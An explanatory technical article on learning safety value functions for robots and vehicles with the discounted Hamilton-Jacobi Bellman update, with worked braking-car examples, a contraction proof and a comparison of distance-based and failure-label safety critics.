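# Learning safety value functions from distance to failure with the Hamilton-Jacobi Bellman update

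## What does a safety value function tell an agent?

A safety value function assigns a number to every situation a machine can be in. The number is positive if the machine can still avoid failure by acting well from then on, and negative if it will fail whatever it does. Engineers want such functions for cars, drones and walking robots, where a crash or fall often results from a mistake made seconds earlier.

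Safety value functions come from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory used to find the situations from which a controller can keep a system out of a forbidden region. The classical computation requires a mathematical model of the system and a grid over all its possible situations, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a situation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at about six such quantities. Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning to learn the function from experience.

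### States, actions and ordinary value

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a decision-making program, called the agent, learns by trying things and seeing what follows. A *state*, written x, describes the situation at one moment. For a car on a straight road, the distance to the obstacle ahead and the speed may be enough. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses five numbers for a car on a race track, two for its position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. An *action*, written u, is what the agent chooses. In the race-track example, the agent chooses a forward acceleration and a turning acceleration, both within fixed limits. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next under an action, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state.

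In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a number called the *reward* at each step, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. The *value function* V(x) is the total reward the agent can expect from state x if it acts as well as possible. A total over an endless future may be infinite, so the sum multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, rewards are weighted as if every step had a 1% chance of being the last, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight and a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) interpret 1/(1−γ) as an effective horizon, which is 100 steps here.

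Adding up whole futures one by one would be hopeless, and there is a shortcut. The total from a state equals the reward for the next step plus γ times the total from wherever that step leads. The *Bellman update*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, turns this into a procedure:

V(x) ← max over u of [ r(x,u) + γ V(x′) ]

Here r(x,u) is the reward for taking action u in state x, and x′ is the next state. We start with any guess for V and repeatedly apply the update to every state. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.99. A first guess of 0 becomes 1, then 1.99, then about 2.97, and gradually approaches 100. The update leaves a value of 100 unchanged, because 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

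An agent that has no model of the transitions can do much the same thing from samples. For each state x and action u, it keeps a score Q(x,u), which is the total discounted reward it expects if it takes u now and acts well afterwards. The value of a state is the largest Q among its actions. After each real step, the agent moves the score towards r + γ max over u′ of Q(x′,u′). This method is called Q-learning, and *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) applies it to safety. When there are too many states to list in a table, a neural network approximates the scores.

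### Failed, unsafe and safe states

To define safety, the designer first specifies a *failure set*, the states that the agent must never enter. This is usually the easy part. For a simulated two-legged walker, Eisele and colleagues count a state as a failure when the body's height leaves a fixed range or the torso leans too far.

A state is *safe* if at least one policy can avoid failure forever from there, and *unsafe* if none can. The unsafe states include every failed state and some states where the agent has not failed yet.

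The middle group, unsafe but not yet failed, causes most of the difficulty. Sue and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h, 1 m from the curb. It hasn't hit the curb yet, but it will, because stopping in that space would take a deceleration of about 25 times gravity. At 1 km from the curb, the same car has many ways to avoid it. Similarly, the walker can't correct a jump that was too high once it is in the air, so it has to control the height before take-off. An action can break no rule now and still lead to a state where catastrophe is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

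The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Eisele and colleagues point out that "safe states" means different things in different papers. They call a state safe as long as it has not failed, so a stumbling robot that can no longer avoid a fall is "safe" but "unviable". Sue and colleagues reserve "unsafe" for states that have already failed and call states that can no longer avoid failure "irrecoverable". Fernández Fisac's university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses "failure set" and "unsafe set" in the sense given above.

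Another difference is that the unsafe set depends on how the agent can move, while the failure set does not. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver crossing a forest. The failure set is where the trees are, which is the same for any vehicle. The unsafe set, which control theorists call the backward reachable tube, contains every combination of position and speed from which this particular car can no longer miss a tree, so it changes with the car. The paper also proves that a driver who must never hit a tree and a driver who must never enter an unsafe state have exactly the same best policies, because anyone who enters an unsafe state will later hit a tree. Safe driving alone therefore cannot show an observer which of the two sets the driver was trying to avoid.

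An agent can identify doomed states by looking a few steps ahead for a crash if those states lead to failure quickly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps. Sue and colleagues do not make this assumption. An example from Eisele and colleagues shows a possible reason to avoid it. A car on a slope, with too little torque to climb back up, will crash at the bottom whatever the driver does. If the slope is long, the car may be doomed long before it crashes, and a short look ahead would not detect the problem.

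All these definitions assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. When results are random, "no policy can avoid failure" is too strict a test, so Eisele and colleagues count a state as viable if some policy avoids failure over a set number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses a small δ.

### A car braking for a wall

The simplest example that has all three kinds of state is a car driving straight at a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed and a the strongest deceleration that its brakes can produce. Under full braking the car stops after v/a seconds, and in that time it covers v²/(2a) metres. Nothing else the driver can do keeps the car further from the wall, so the best achievable smallest distance is

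V = d − v²/(2a)

If d = 10 m and a = 5 m/s², a car moving at 8 m/s needs 6.4 m to stop. V is then 3.6 m, which means the driver can keep at least that much road between the bumper and the wall. At 10 m/s the car needs all 10 m, so V is 0, the safety boundary. At 12 m/s it needs 14.4 m, so V is −4.4 m.

The value is negative because the formula treats the wall as a line the car could cross and counts distance beyond that line as negative. A value of −4.4 m means the car would need 4.4 m more road to stop. Even with the brakes fully on from the first instant, it reaches the wall at about 6.6 m/s, or 24 km/h.

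The measured distance is 10 m in all three cases, whether the car can stop comfortably or is certain to crash, so distance to failure is not a safety value. The two are equal only when the car is standing still. On a wet road that halves the braking deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the car at 8 m/s needs 12.8 m to stop, and its value drops from 3.6 m to −2.8 m even though its distance to the wall is still 10 m.

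A car's heading can also make its safety value differ from its distance to failure. In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) show camera views from a simulated racing car at a constant 10 m/s. The learned safety scores for these views do not simply follow the distance to the edge of the road. A car near the edge and running parallel to it may be safer than one further away and pointing straight at it.

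The same arithmetic can score actions. Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s, and the driver must commit to one action for the next half second. If he brakes fully, the car ends up 6.625 m from the wall at 5.5 m/s, where the value is still 3.6 m. If he coasts, it ends up 6 m from the wall at 8 m/s, where the value is −0.4 m. Coasting therefore takes the car from safe to unsafe, even though it hasn't reached the wall yet.

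### Failure labels and margin functions

An agent that has the braking formula has nothing to learn. For most machines nobody has such a formula, so the learner must work from a signal about its current state. Two kinds of signal are common.

A *failure label* is 1 when the agent is in the failure set and 0 otherwise. The label can come from a collision sensor or from a person who watches a recording and marks the crashes. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses only binary signals like this because they are easier to provide than graded costs.

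A *margin function*, l(x), is a continuous signal that is negative exactly in the failure set. It is typically a signed distance, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle when the agent is outside it and minus the depth of penetration when inside. Wang and colleagues call it the target function. For Chen and colleagues' racing car, it is the distance to the edge of the road or to an obstacle, which the car has to sense or estimate. Some authors reverse the sign. Ganai and colleagues, for instance, use a function that is positive in the failure set and zero elsewhere, so a reader has to reverse their inequalities before comparing formulas.

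The table below gives the signals and the safety value for the braking car. Its last row shows the car from the third row once it is 1 m beyond the face of the wall, a point it can reach only in this idealised model.

| State of the car | Failure label | Margin l(x) | Safety value V(x) | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m away, 8 m/s | 0 | 10 m | 3.6 m | safe |
| 10 m away, 10 m/s | 0 | 10 m | 0 m | safe, on the boundary |
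| 10 m away, 12 m/s | 0 | 10 m | −4.4 m | unsafe, not yet failed |
| 1 m past the wall's face, 5.8 m/s | 1 | −1 m | −4.4 m | failed |

Neither the label nor the margin changes across the first three rows. The cars differ in speed, which is part of the state but is not used to compute either signal. A learner that receives only the label or only the margin has to work out the last two columns by observing what happens next.

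The two signals do differ once the car at 12 m/s starts braking as hard as it can. The label stays at 0 for a little over a second and then jumps to 1, while the margin shrinks steadily from 10 m to 0 and then turns negative. The safety value stays at −4.4 m throughout, because it already included the crash when braking began.

Wang and colleagues write the general definition in terms of the margin. In discrete steps it is

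V(x) = max over policies of [ min over all times t ≥ 0 of l(x_t) ]

where x_t is the state t steps after the start at x. Each policy produces a path, each path has a worst moment, and V is the margin at the worst moment on the best path. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so a long good stretch can make up for one disaster. A minimum allows no such compensation. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 make up the whole safe set, the largest region in which an agent can remain indefinitely without failing. That is why the car that stops with its bumper exactly at the wall counts as safe in the table.

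An agent needs to judge an action before taking it, so it can use a *safety critic*, a learned function Q(x,u) that scores how safe it is to take action u in state x. For the driver's two options above, a perfect distance-based critic would give 3.6 m for braking and −0.4 m for coasting, and a safety filter could then reject coasting. A critic trained on failure labels has a different scale. Without discounting, the critic in *Recovery RL* estimates the probability that the agent will ever violate a constraint, so a high score means danger.

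## How does the Hamilton-Jacobi update turn distances into safety values?

The definition of the safety value covers every policy and every future moment, so nobody can compute it by trying every path. The Bellman update avoids the same difficulty for ordinary rewards by splitting a long sum into its first term and the rest, and a minimum can be split in the same way.

### The equation without discounting

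Suppose an agent starts in x and then passes through x_1, x_2 and so on. The smallest margin on the whole path is either the margin at the start or the smallest margin on the rest of the path, whichever is lower:

min over t ≥ 0 of l(x_t) = min{ l(x), min over t ≥ 1 of l(x_t) }

The agent wants this number to be as large as possible. It can't change l(x), because it is already in x, so its choices affect only the rest of the path. If its first action leads to x′, the best it can achieve on the rest is V(x′), by the definition of V. This gives

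V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

Control theorists usually write the definition with a supremum (sup) instead of a maximum, because with infinitely many policies, an agent may be able to get arbitrarily close to a best margin without any one policy reaching it. The difference doesn't matter for the examples here.

The max represents the agent choosing the action whose next state has the highest value. The min keeps the lower of the present margin and that value, which accounts for everything that follows. For the car 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s, half a second of full braking leads to a state with a value of 3.6 m, and half a second of coasting leads to one with a value of −0.4 m. The max selects 3.6 m, and the min keeps it because it is lower than the present margin of 10 m. This is the distance left when the car stops, and the equation carries it back, step by step, to the moment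 when braking began.

A chain of five states with margins 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1 shows how the update works when the learner starts with only distances. The agent can only move one state to the right, towards failure, and it stays in state 5 once it gets there. The initial estimate of each state's safety value is its margin, V = l. Each sweep then applies the equation to all five states at once, using the values from the previous sweep.

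| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess, V = l | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| After sweep 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| After sweep 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| After sweep 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| After sweep 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

After k sweeps, each entry is the smallest margin the agent will meet within k steps. The −1 moves back one state per sweep and reaches every state after four sweeps. This is correct because the agent can only move towards failure, so it will fail from any state. Before then, some values are too high. For example, state 1 still has a value of 2 after two sweeps, although an agent there will certainly fail. If a simulator runs at 50 steps per second and a crash is three seconds away, it takes 150 sweeps for the crash to affect the current state's value.

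The chain has no choices in it, so the max has no effect. If the agent can also choose to stop in state 3, the first sweep gives (3, 2, 2, −1, −1) and the second gives (2, 2, 2, −1, −1), after which the values stop changing. States 1 to 3 are safe with a value of 2, because the agent can drive to state 3 and wait there. State 4 has a value of −1 despite its positive margin, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states lies between states 3 and 4, which the margins alone do not show.

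### Continuous time and a worst-case opponent

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability was originally a theory of machines that move continuously, and its central equation is what remains of the step-by-step equation as the steps shrink to nothing. Let f(x,u) be the rate at which the state changes under action u. Let V(x,t) be the safety value with a deadline, so that the agent starts at some time t before zero and has to avoid failure only until time zero. Over a short step Δt,

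V(x,t) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(x + f(x,u)Δt, t + Δt) }

Subtract V(x,t) from both sides, divide the part that describes the change by Δt, and let Δt shrink. The result is

0 = min{ l(x) − V(x,t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · f(x,u) }, with V(x,0) = l(x)

*Certified Learning of Safety Certificates* (Choi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form, called a variational inequality, to compute the largest safe set. The gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each quantity in the state, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the machine moves. Neither expression inside the braces may be negative, and at least one must be zero. If l(x) − V is zero, the present moment is the worst one on the best path. If it is positive, the worst moment lies ahead, and the best action keeps V constant until then.

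The braking formula V = d − v²/(2a) satisfies this inequality. With a deadline far enough away, V does not depend on t. The distance d decreases at the rate v, and the speed v decreases at the rate b, the deceleration the driver chooses between 0 and a. V therefore changes at the rate −v + vb/a. Full braking makes this rate zero, its largest possible value, and l − V = v²/(2a) is never negative, so the inequality holds. Coasting makes the rate −v, so at 8 m/s the safety value falls by 8 m every second, which is why half a second of coasting lowered it from 3.6 m to −0.4 m.

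Real machines also meet wind, slippery roads and other drivers. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, treat all of these as an opponent. One player steers the system away from the failure set, and the other player, whose input is the disturbance d, steers it towards the failure set. Fernández Fisac writes the resulting inequality in his lecture as

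0 = min{ l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x,u,d) }

and in discrete steps it becomes V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) }. For a driver who doesn't know whether the road is dry or wet, the opponent chooses the wet road, and the car at 10 m and 8 m/s gets the wet-road value of −2.8 m.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the game with two aircraft that count as colliding when they come within five miles of each other. The unsafe set stretches many miles ahead of the aircraft but hardly any distance behind it, because the aircraft always moves forward.

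Taking the minimum with l(x) at every step ensures that a trajectory that enters the failure set counts as unsafe even if it later leaves. If the state were checked only at time zero, when the game ends, the evading player could drive into the failure set, leave before then, and still count as safe. Mitchell and colleagues' proof rules this out by allowing the opponent to freeze the motion at any moment, which has the same effect as taking the minimum.

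The opponent in this game knows the evader's current input but none of its future inputs. Mitchell and colleagues accept this small advantage because it can make the unsafe set too large but never too small. They acknowledge that treating an unknown constant, such as a vehicle's mass, as the opponent's input may be too pessimistic, since the opponent can change it from one instant to the next. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Akametalu (2018) illustrates a practical drawback of pessimism with a vehicle approaching a yellow light. If the designer allows for drag forces much greater than the real ones, the vehicle may brake unnecessarily and arrive late.

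### Why a grid runs out of room

The traditional way to solve the inequality is to lay a grid over the state space, store a value at every grid point and work backwards from the deadline. With 100 grid points per quantity, the braking car's two quantities require 10,000 values, while a system with six quantities requires a trillion, or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Mitchell and colleagues point out that in three dimensions, halving the grid spacing multiplies the running time by at least eight.

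Estimates of the practical limit on dimensions differ only slightly. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could examine systems of one to three dimensions interactively, while four or five were "slow but feasible". *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* cites a four-dimensional computation that took three days and puts the limit for exact computation at five dimensions. Akametalu puts it at six, as do Ganai and colleagues. Faster computers don't raise the limit much, because on the grid above, a machine with 100 times the memory can handle only one more dimension.

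Faster methods exist for some systems. Akametalu mentions splitting a large problem into smaller ones when the dynamics have a suitable structure, and approximating the safe set by ellipsoids or flat-sided shapes. He adds that these methods are usually less general and often require linear dynamics. A walking robot with contacts and a dozen joints rarely meets these requirements.

### Why this equation is a poor learning target

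Instead of using a grid, one can train a neural network on transitions that an agent records as it drives, adjusting the network until the two sides of V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) } agree. However, incorrect value functions can also satisfy this equation, so the network may learn one of them.

The equation holds if V = c in every state, for any constant c no larger than the smallest margin. Every action leads to a state with value c, so the max is c. The margin l(x) is never below c, so the min is also c. In the chain where the agent can stop in state 3, the correct values are (2, 2, 2, −1, −1), but −100 in all five states also satisfies the equation. A network that outputs −100 everywhere has zero training error but classifies every state as unsafe.

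The wrong solutions are always too low. Let W be any solution. The equation implies that W(x) is at most l(x), and that some action leads from x to a state where W is at least as high. If an agent keeps taking such actions, W never falls, so the margin never drops below W(x). The best achievable smallest margin, V(x), is therefore at least W(x). This makes the true safety value the highest of all the solutions.

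The sweeps over the chain gave the right values because they started from V = l, which is at or above every solution, and lowered V until it reached the highest one. The end condition V(x,0) = l(x) provides a similar safeguard in the continuous-time problem. Without the deadline, the constants also satisfy the variational inequality, because their gradient is zero.

We can't rely on careful initialization with a neural network, because its initial outputs are more or less arbitrary and every round of fitting leaves some error. Suppose the network mistakenly gives state 3 a value of −3 and state 4 a lower value. The agent can wait in state 3, so the new target is min{2, −3} = −3. This equals the mistaken value, so further training on that transition won't correct it.

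The undiscounted update is not a contraction. A contraction brings any two value estimates closer together by at least a fixed proportion, so repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting estimate. The undiscounted update can leave two estimates as far apart as they were. For example, the constant estimates −1 and −5 remain 4 apart after a million sweeps. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies safety values to humanoid robots, gives this as the reason the undiscounted equation is unsuitable as a direct source of learning targets.

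### The Hamilton-Jacobi update

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, use a discount factor to repair the equation. Fisac is the Fernández Fisac of the lecture. With γ between 0 and 1, the update is

V(x) ← (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

This is the discounted Hamilton-Jacobi Bellman update, or HJ update. *λ-Reachability* replaces the min in this formula with a max, because its positive values mean failure, and uses the action of one fixed policy instead of taking the max over u.

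Discounting had entered reachability analysis shortly before. Akametalu's thesis ends with a formulation that takes the minimum of discounted rewards, partly to make a safety analysis easier to adapt when the system model changes. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) credits this formulation with making reachability compatible with standard reinforcement learning methods, and Fisac and colleagues with a "conceptual bridge" between the two fields.

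The HJ update uses γ to take a weighted average of two numbers, since a safety value has no sum of rewards to discount. The margin that the agent measures now has weight 1 − γ, and the right-hand side of the undiscounted equation has weight γ. At γ = 0.99, the measured margin gets 1% of the weight in each target and the undiscounted right-hand side gets 99%.

*λ-Reachability* interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. The episode ends in the current state with probability 1 − γ, and the agent's score is then the margin there. Otherwise, the episode continues, and the score is the lower of the current margin and the value of the next state.

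V equals the average smallest margin over episodes of random length only in some cases. Suppose the margins along a path are 2, then 4, then 1 forever, and γ is 0.5. Half of the episodes end at the first state with a smallest margin of 2, a quarter end one step later, still with 2, and the remaining quarter reach the 1, so the average is 1.75. The HJ update gives 1 for the last state, 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 for the middle one and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × min{2, 2.5} = 2 for the first. The two results differ because the update averages over the future before comparing it with the present margin. They are the same if the margins never increase along the path.

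The small share of measured distance eliminates the false constants. If V = c everywhere, the update returns (1 − γ) l(x) + γc, which equals c only where l(x) = c. In the chain where the agent can stop in state 3, if every value starts at −100 and γ = 0.9, the value of state 3 becomes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.8 after one sweep and −80.62 after two. Its error relative to the correct value of 2 starts at 102 and shrinks by a tenth each sweep, so the value turns positive on the 38th sweep.

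### Why the update has exactly one answer

To prove the contraction, let V and W be any two estimates, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state.

1. For each action, V(x′) and W(x′) differ by at most D. Their maxima over the actions then also differ by at most D. If the best next state according to V has the value 7, W gives that same state at least 7 − D, so the maximum of W can't be lower than that. The same holds with V and W exchanged.
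2. Taking the minimum with l(x) cannot widen the gap. If both numbers are below l(x), they stay as they are. If both are above it, both become l(x). If only one is above it, that one comes down towards the other.
3. The update multiplies the results by γ and adds (1 − γ) l(x) to each. The added term is the same for both estimates and cancels in the difference.

After one update, the two estimates therefore differ by at most γD in every state. If both were solutions, the update would leave them unchanged, so D would be at most γD. For γ below 1, that is possible only if D = 0, so there can't be two different solutions. The Banach fixed-point theorem, a standard result about contractions, guarantees that a solution exists and that repeated updates approach it from any bounded starting guess. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026)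 states the theorem for functions Q(x,u) of both state and action, which is the form required for a safety critic. The argument also holds with a worst-case opponent, because taking the minimum over d, like taking the maximum over u, can't increase the largest difference between the estimates.

The proof also shows how fast the estimates converge. At γ = 0.9, the gap between an estimate and the solution falls to 1% of its starting size within 44 sweeps. This may take 459 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999, which is a reason not to choose γ too close to 1. A much lower γ also has a drawback, because the solution for γ below 1 is not quite the true safety value and can be positive in states where failure is already unavoidable. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value, as both *λ-Reachability* and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement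 Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* state.

The theorem guarantees convergence only for exact sweeps over every state. Training a neural network on samples may not converge, because the network makes fitting errors and a change to its output in one state also changes its output in others. The target is still right, since only one function satisfies the equation everywhere and a false constant no longer has zero error.

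### The training loop

A safety critic applies the update to state-action pairs. Its equation is

Q(x,u) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u′ of Q(x′,u′) }

where x′ is the state that follows when the agent takes u in x. Training then goes as follows.

1. The agent takes an action u in state x and stores the transition, which consists of x, u, the margin l(x) and the next state x′. It has to record the margin at every step, not only when something goes wrong.
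2. The learner draws a batch of stored transitions and computes a target for each, y = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u′ of Q(x′,u′) }. If the episode ended in x because the agent had failed, there is no next state, and the target is just l(x).
3. The learner moves Q(x,u) towards y. In a table, this means adding α(y − Q(x,u)) to the old score, where the learning rate α is a small positive number. With a neural network, the learner adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(x,u) and y.
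4. If a separate network chooses the safety actions, the learner adjusts that network so that its actions get higher scores from the critic.
5. After many rounds, the learner raises γ a little towards 1 and continues from the present critic.

In the car example, the car coasts for half a second from 10 m at 8 m/s. An untrained critic might give coasting a score of 2 m and the next state a best score of 1 m, although the next state's true value is −0.4 m. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × min{10, 1} = 1.09 m. At a learning rate of 0.1, the score for coasting falls from 2 m to 1.909 m. Meanwhile, updates on transitions closer to the wall lower the best score of the next state. Once that score reaches −0.4 m, the target for coasting is about −0.3 m, and further updates pull the score for coasting below zero. The critic then predicts that coasting here leads to a crash, although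 the stored transition contains no crash.

The training data must include some failures, or at least some negative margins. If every margin is positive, then once the critic's scores are all positive, every target is positive too, and the critic rates no state as unsafe. Developers therefore usually train these critics in a simulator, where the agent can crash as often as necessary. The transitions can come from any policy, including a reckless one, because the target depends only on what followed one action and on the critic's scores for the next state.

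In the discrete-action form, the agent has a short list of possible actions, such as brake, coast, steer left and steer right. The network outputs a score for each action, and the learner compares the scores to find the maximum. This doesn't require a separate network, so step 4 is unnecessary. The method is ordinary Q-learning with the HJ target in place of the reward-based one.

When actions vary continuously, as steering angles and motor torques do, the learner can't compare them all. The actor-critic form adds a second network, the actor, which outputs one action π(x) for each state. The target uses Q(x′, π(x′)) in place of the max, so the critic, Q, estimates how safe the actor's behaviour is. Step 4 then trains the actor to choose actions that raise Q(x, π(x)).

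A critic trained with the actor's own actions estimates how safe the agent is under that actor, and no actor can do better than the best policy. If the actor brakes clumsily, the critic will give negative values to states that a better driver could survive. The critic can also overestimate safety, because an actor trained to find high scores tends to choose actions that the critic overrates, and the inflated scores then enter the next targets.

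To prepare for a worst-case disturbance, the learner can train a third network that chooses d to lower the same score. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this combination of a discounted safety value and an opponent, and credits Fisac and colleagues with the discount that makes it learnable.

Step 5 raises γ gradually to balance speed and accuracy. With γ = 0.9, the errors in a new critic's arbitrary starting values fade quickly, but failures more than a few dozen steps away have almost no effect on its values. With γ = 0.999 from the beginning, the starting errors would last for thousands of rounds. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999 lets each later stage start with a critic that is already roughly right, so the slow convergence of these stages matters less.

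### The experiments of 2019

Fisac and colleagues tested the update for correctness and for scale. To test correctness, they ran Q-learning with the new target and compared the safety results with numerical solutions and with analytic ones, which come from a formula like the one for the braking car. Mitchell and colleagues had tested their grid solver in much the same way, on a three-dimensional, two-vehicle problem with a known exact solution. Such a comparison is strong evidence because it can expose errors in either direction, but it is only possible for systems that have a known formula or are feasible to solve numerically.

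To test whether the method scales, Fisac and colleagues learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. They used both value learning and policy gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy's parameters to improve its results. For an 18-dimensional system, a grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10^36 values. A grid with only ten points per dimension would still need 10^18 values, which would take up eight million terabytes at eight bytes each.

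Because of the same arithmetic, nobody has a grid solution to compare with the 18-dimensional result. Researchers can instead run the learned policy in the simulator, but this is better at revealing states wrongly rated safe than states wrongly rated unsafe. If the policy crashes from a state with a positive value, something is wrong with the critic or the policy. When it crashes from a state with a negative value, the critic may be right, or a better policy might have survived.

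## Why can distances separate safe from unsafe states better than failure labels?

The HJ update needs a measured distance to failure at every step, while many safety critics use only a label that changes from 0 to 1 when the agent fails. In theory, the label is enough to find the safe set exactly, so any advantage of distances must come from how a neural network learns from a limited number of samples.

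### How a critic learns from failure labels

The standard label-based method is SQRL, short for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning", which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced. Its critic predicts the discounted probability of future failure, so high scores mean danger. If C(x) is the failure label of state x, the update is

Q_C(x,u) ← C(x) + γ (1 − C(x)) Q_C(x′,u′)

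where u′ is the action that the policy takes in the next state x′. If the agent has failed in x, the target is 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise the target is γ times the score of the next step. *Recovery RL* uses the same update.

In the chain of five states from the last section, where the agent can only move towards failure, this update with γ = 0.9 gives scores of about 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The score rises as the states get closer to failure, even though failure is unavoidable from all of them.

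The score depends on which policy's behaviour the critic predicts. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if the data come partly from a reckless early policy, a cautious action can look dangerous because of the risks the agent took afterwards. They therefore collect the critic's data with a policy that avoids actions the critic rejects. They still compute the targets with unrestricted actions, because the untrained critic rejected most safe actions.

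Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, worry about the opposite error, a critic that underestimates danger. Their method, CSC, adds a penalty to the training loss:

α × (average score of the actions in the data − average score of the actions the current policy would choose)

Minimising this term raises the predicted failure probability for the policy's actions and lowers it for the recorded ones. If the scores are stored in a table, so that each can change independently, an action's score settles at y + α(π/β − 1), where y is the ordinary target, π is the probability that the policy chooses the action, and β is the action's share of the data for that state.

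Suppose α = 0.5, the policy chooses an action 60% of the time, and the action makes up 30% of the data. Its score rises by 0.5. If the policy instead chooses the action 30% of the time and it makes up 60% of the data, its score falls by 0.25. Averaged over the policy's choices, the shift is never negative, so the critic overestimates danger on average, though not for every action, as Chen and colleagues also note. The size of the shift depends on how unusual the action is in the data, not on how close the agent is to failing.

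### On paper, labels lose nothing

Suppose the system is deterministic, the policy is the best one for safety, and the critic's values are exact. Then every safe state scores 0, because the policy never fails from there. From an unsafe state, the policy can at best delay failure for some number of steps k, so the score is γ^k, which is above 0. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that the discounted risk equals the discount factor raised to the time to failure, and is zero exactly when the controller never fails.

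If the agent in the chain can stop in state 3, the label scores at γ = 0.9 are (0, 0, 0, 0.9, 1). The undiscounted distance values were (2, 2, 2, −1, −1), so both critics put the boundary between states 3 and 4. The label critic puts it there for any γ above 0, but an exact HJ critic can misplace it when γ is below 1, because it can give a positive value to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

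More generally, the sizes of the margins can't affect the safe set in the undiscounted problem. Suppose we replace l with a nondecreasing function of l that keeps its sign, such as l³, l measured in feet, or a version that shrinks all positive margins a thousandfold. The worst moment on each path is still the worst moment, and the best path is still at least as good as any other. The safety value therefore changes in the same way as the margin, so its sign in every state stays the same, and the safe set doesn't change.

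The label is the extreme case of such a relabelling. As Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, observe, replacing the signed distance by −C(x) turns the distance critic into a binary one. Every failed state then has margin −1 and every other state has margin 0, and the safe set is what it was before. (With γ below 1 the argument breaks down, because the HJ update averages margins and their sizes start to count.)

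An agent with exact values and unlimited data would gain nothing from using distances instead of failure labels. But a real critic has errors, and how much they matter depends on whether its values come from distances or labels.

### Failures that are many steps away

An unsafe state k steps from failure scores γ^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. If the critic's error is about 0.05, which would be respectable for a neural network, it can't reliably distinguish safe states from unsafe ones more than about 28 steps from failure at γ = 0.9, or about 8 steps at γ = 0.7. At 50 simulator steps per second, 28 steps last little more than half a second, but the braking car that could not stop in time from 12 m/s took over a second to reach the wall.

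Srinivasan and colleagues intend the discount to limit how far back the failure signal travels. By default they use γ = 0.7 and reject actions that score above 0.1. An action that leads to certain failure six steps later scores 0.118, and one that leads to it seven steps later scores 0.082, so the method would accept the second even with a perfect critic. This is consistent with their safety theorem, which bounds the discounted probability of failure. A score of 0.082 is also ambiguous, because an action with about a 12% chance of failure on the very next step gets the same score.

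A short horizon can still be useful. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at 0.3 m/s, then at 0.4 m/s. While learning the faster speed, it fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. Perhaps a robot like this usually falls soon after entering an unsafe state.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a longer horizon and a lower threshold. They set the threshold to (1 − γ) times the difference between the permitted failure rate and the rate in the previous round of training. At γ = 0.99, the value that Chen and colleagues report for CSC, the threshold is below 0.01. An exact critic could then catch failures more than 450 steps ahead. But a learned critic's errors would have to be smaller than 0.01, or they would determine which actions pass.

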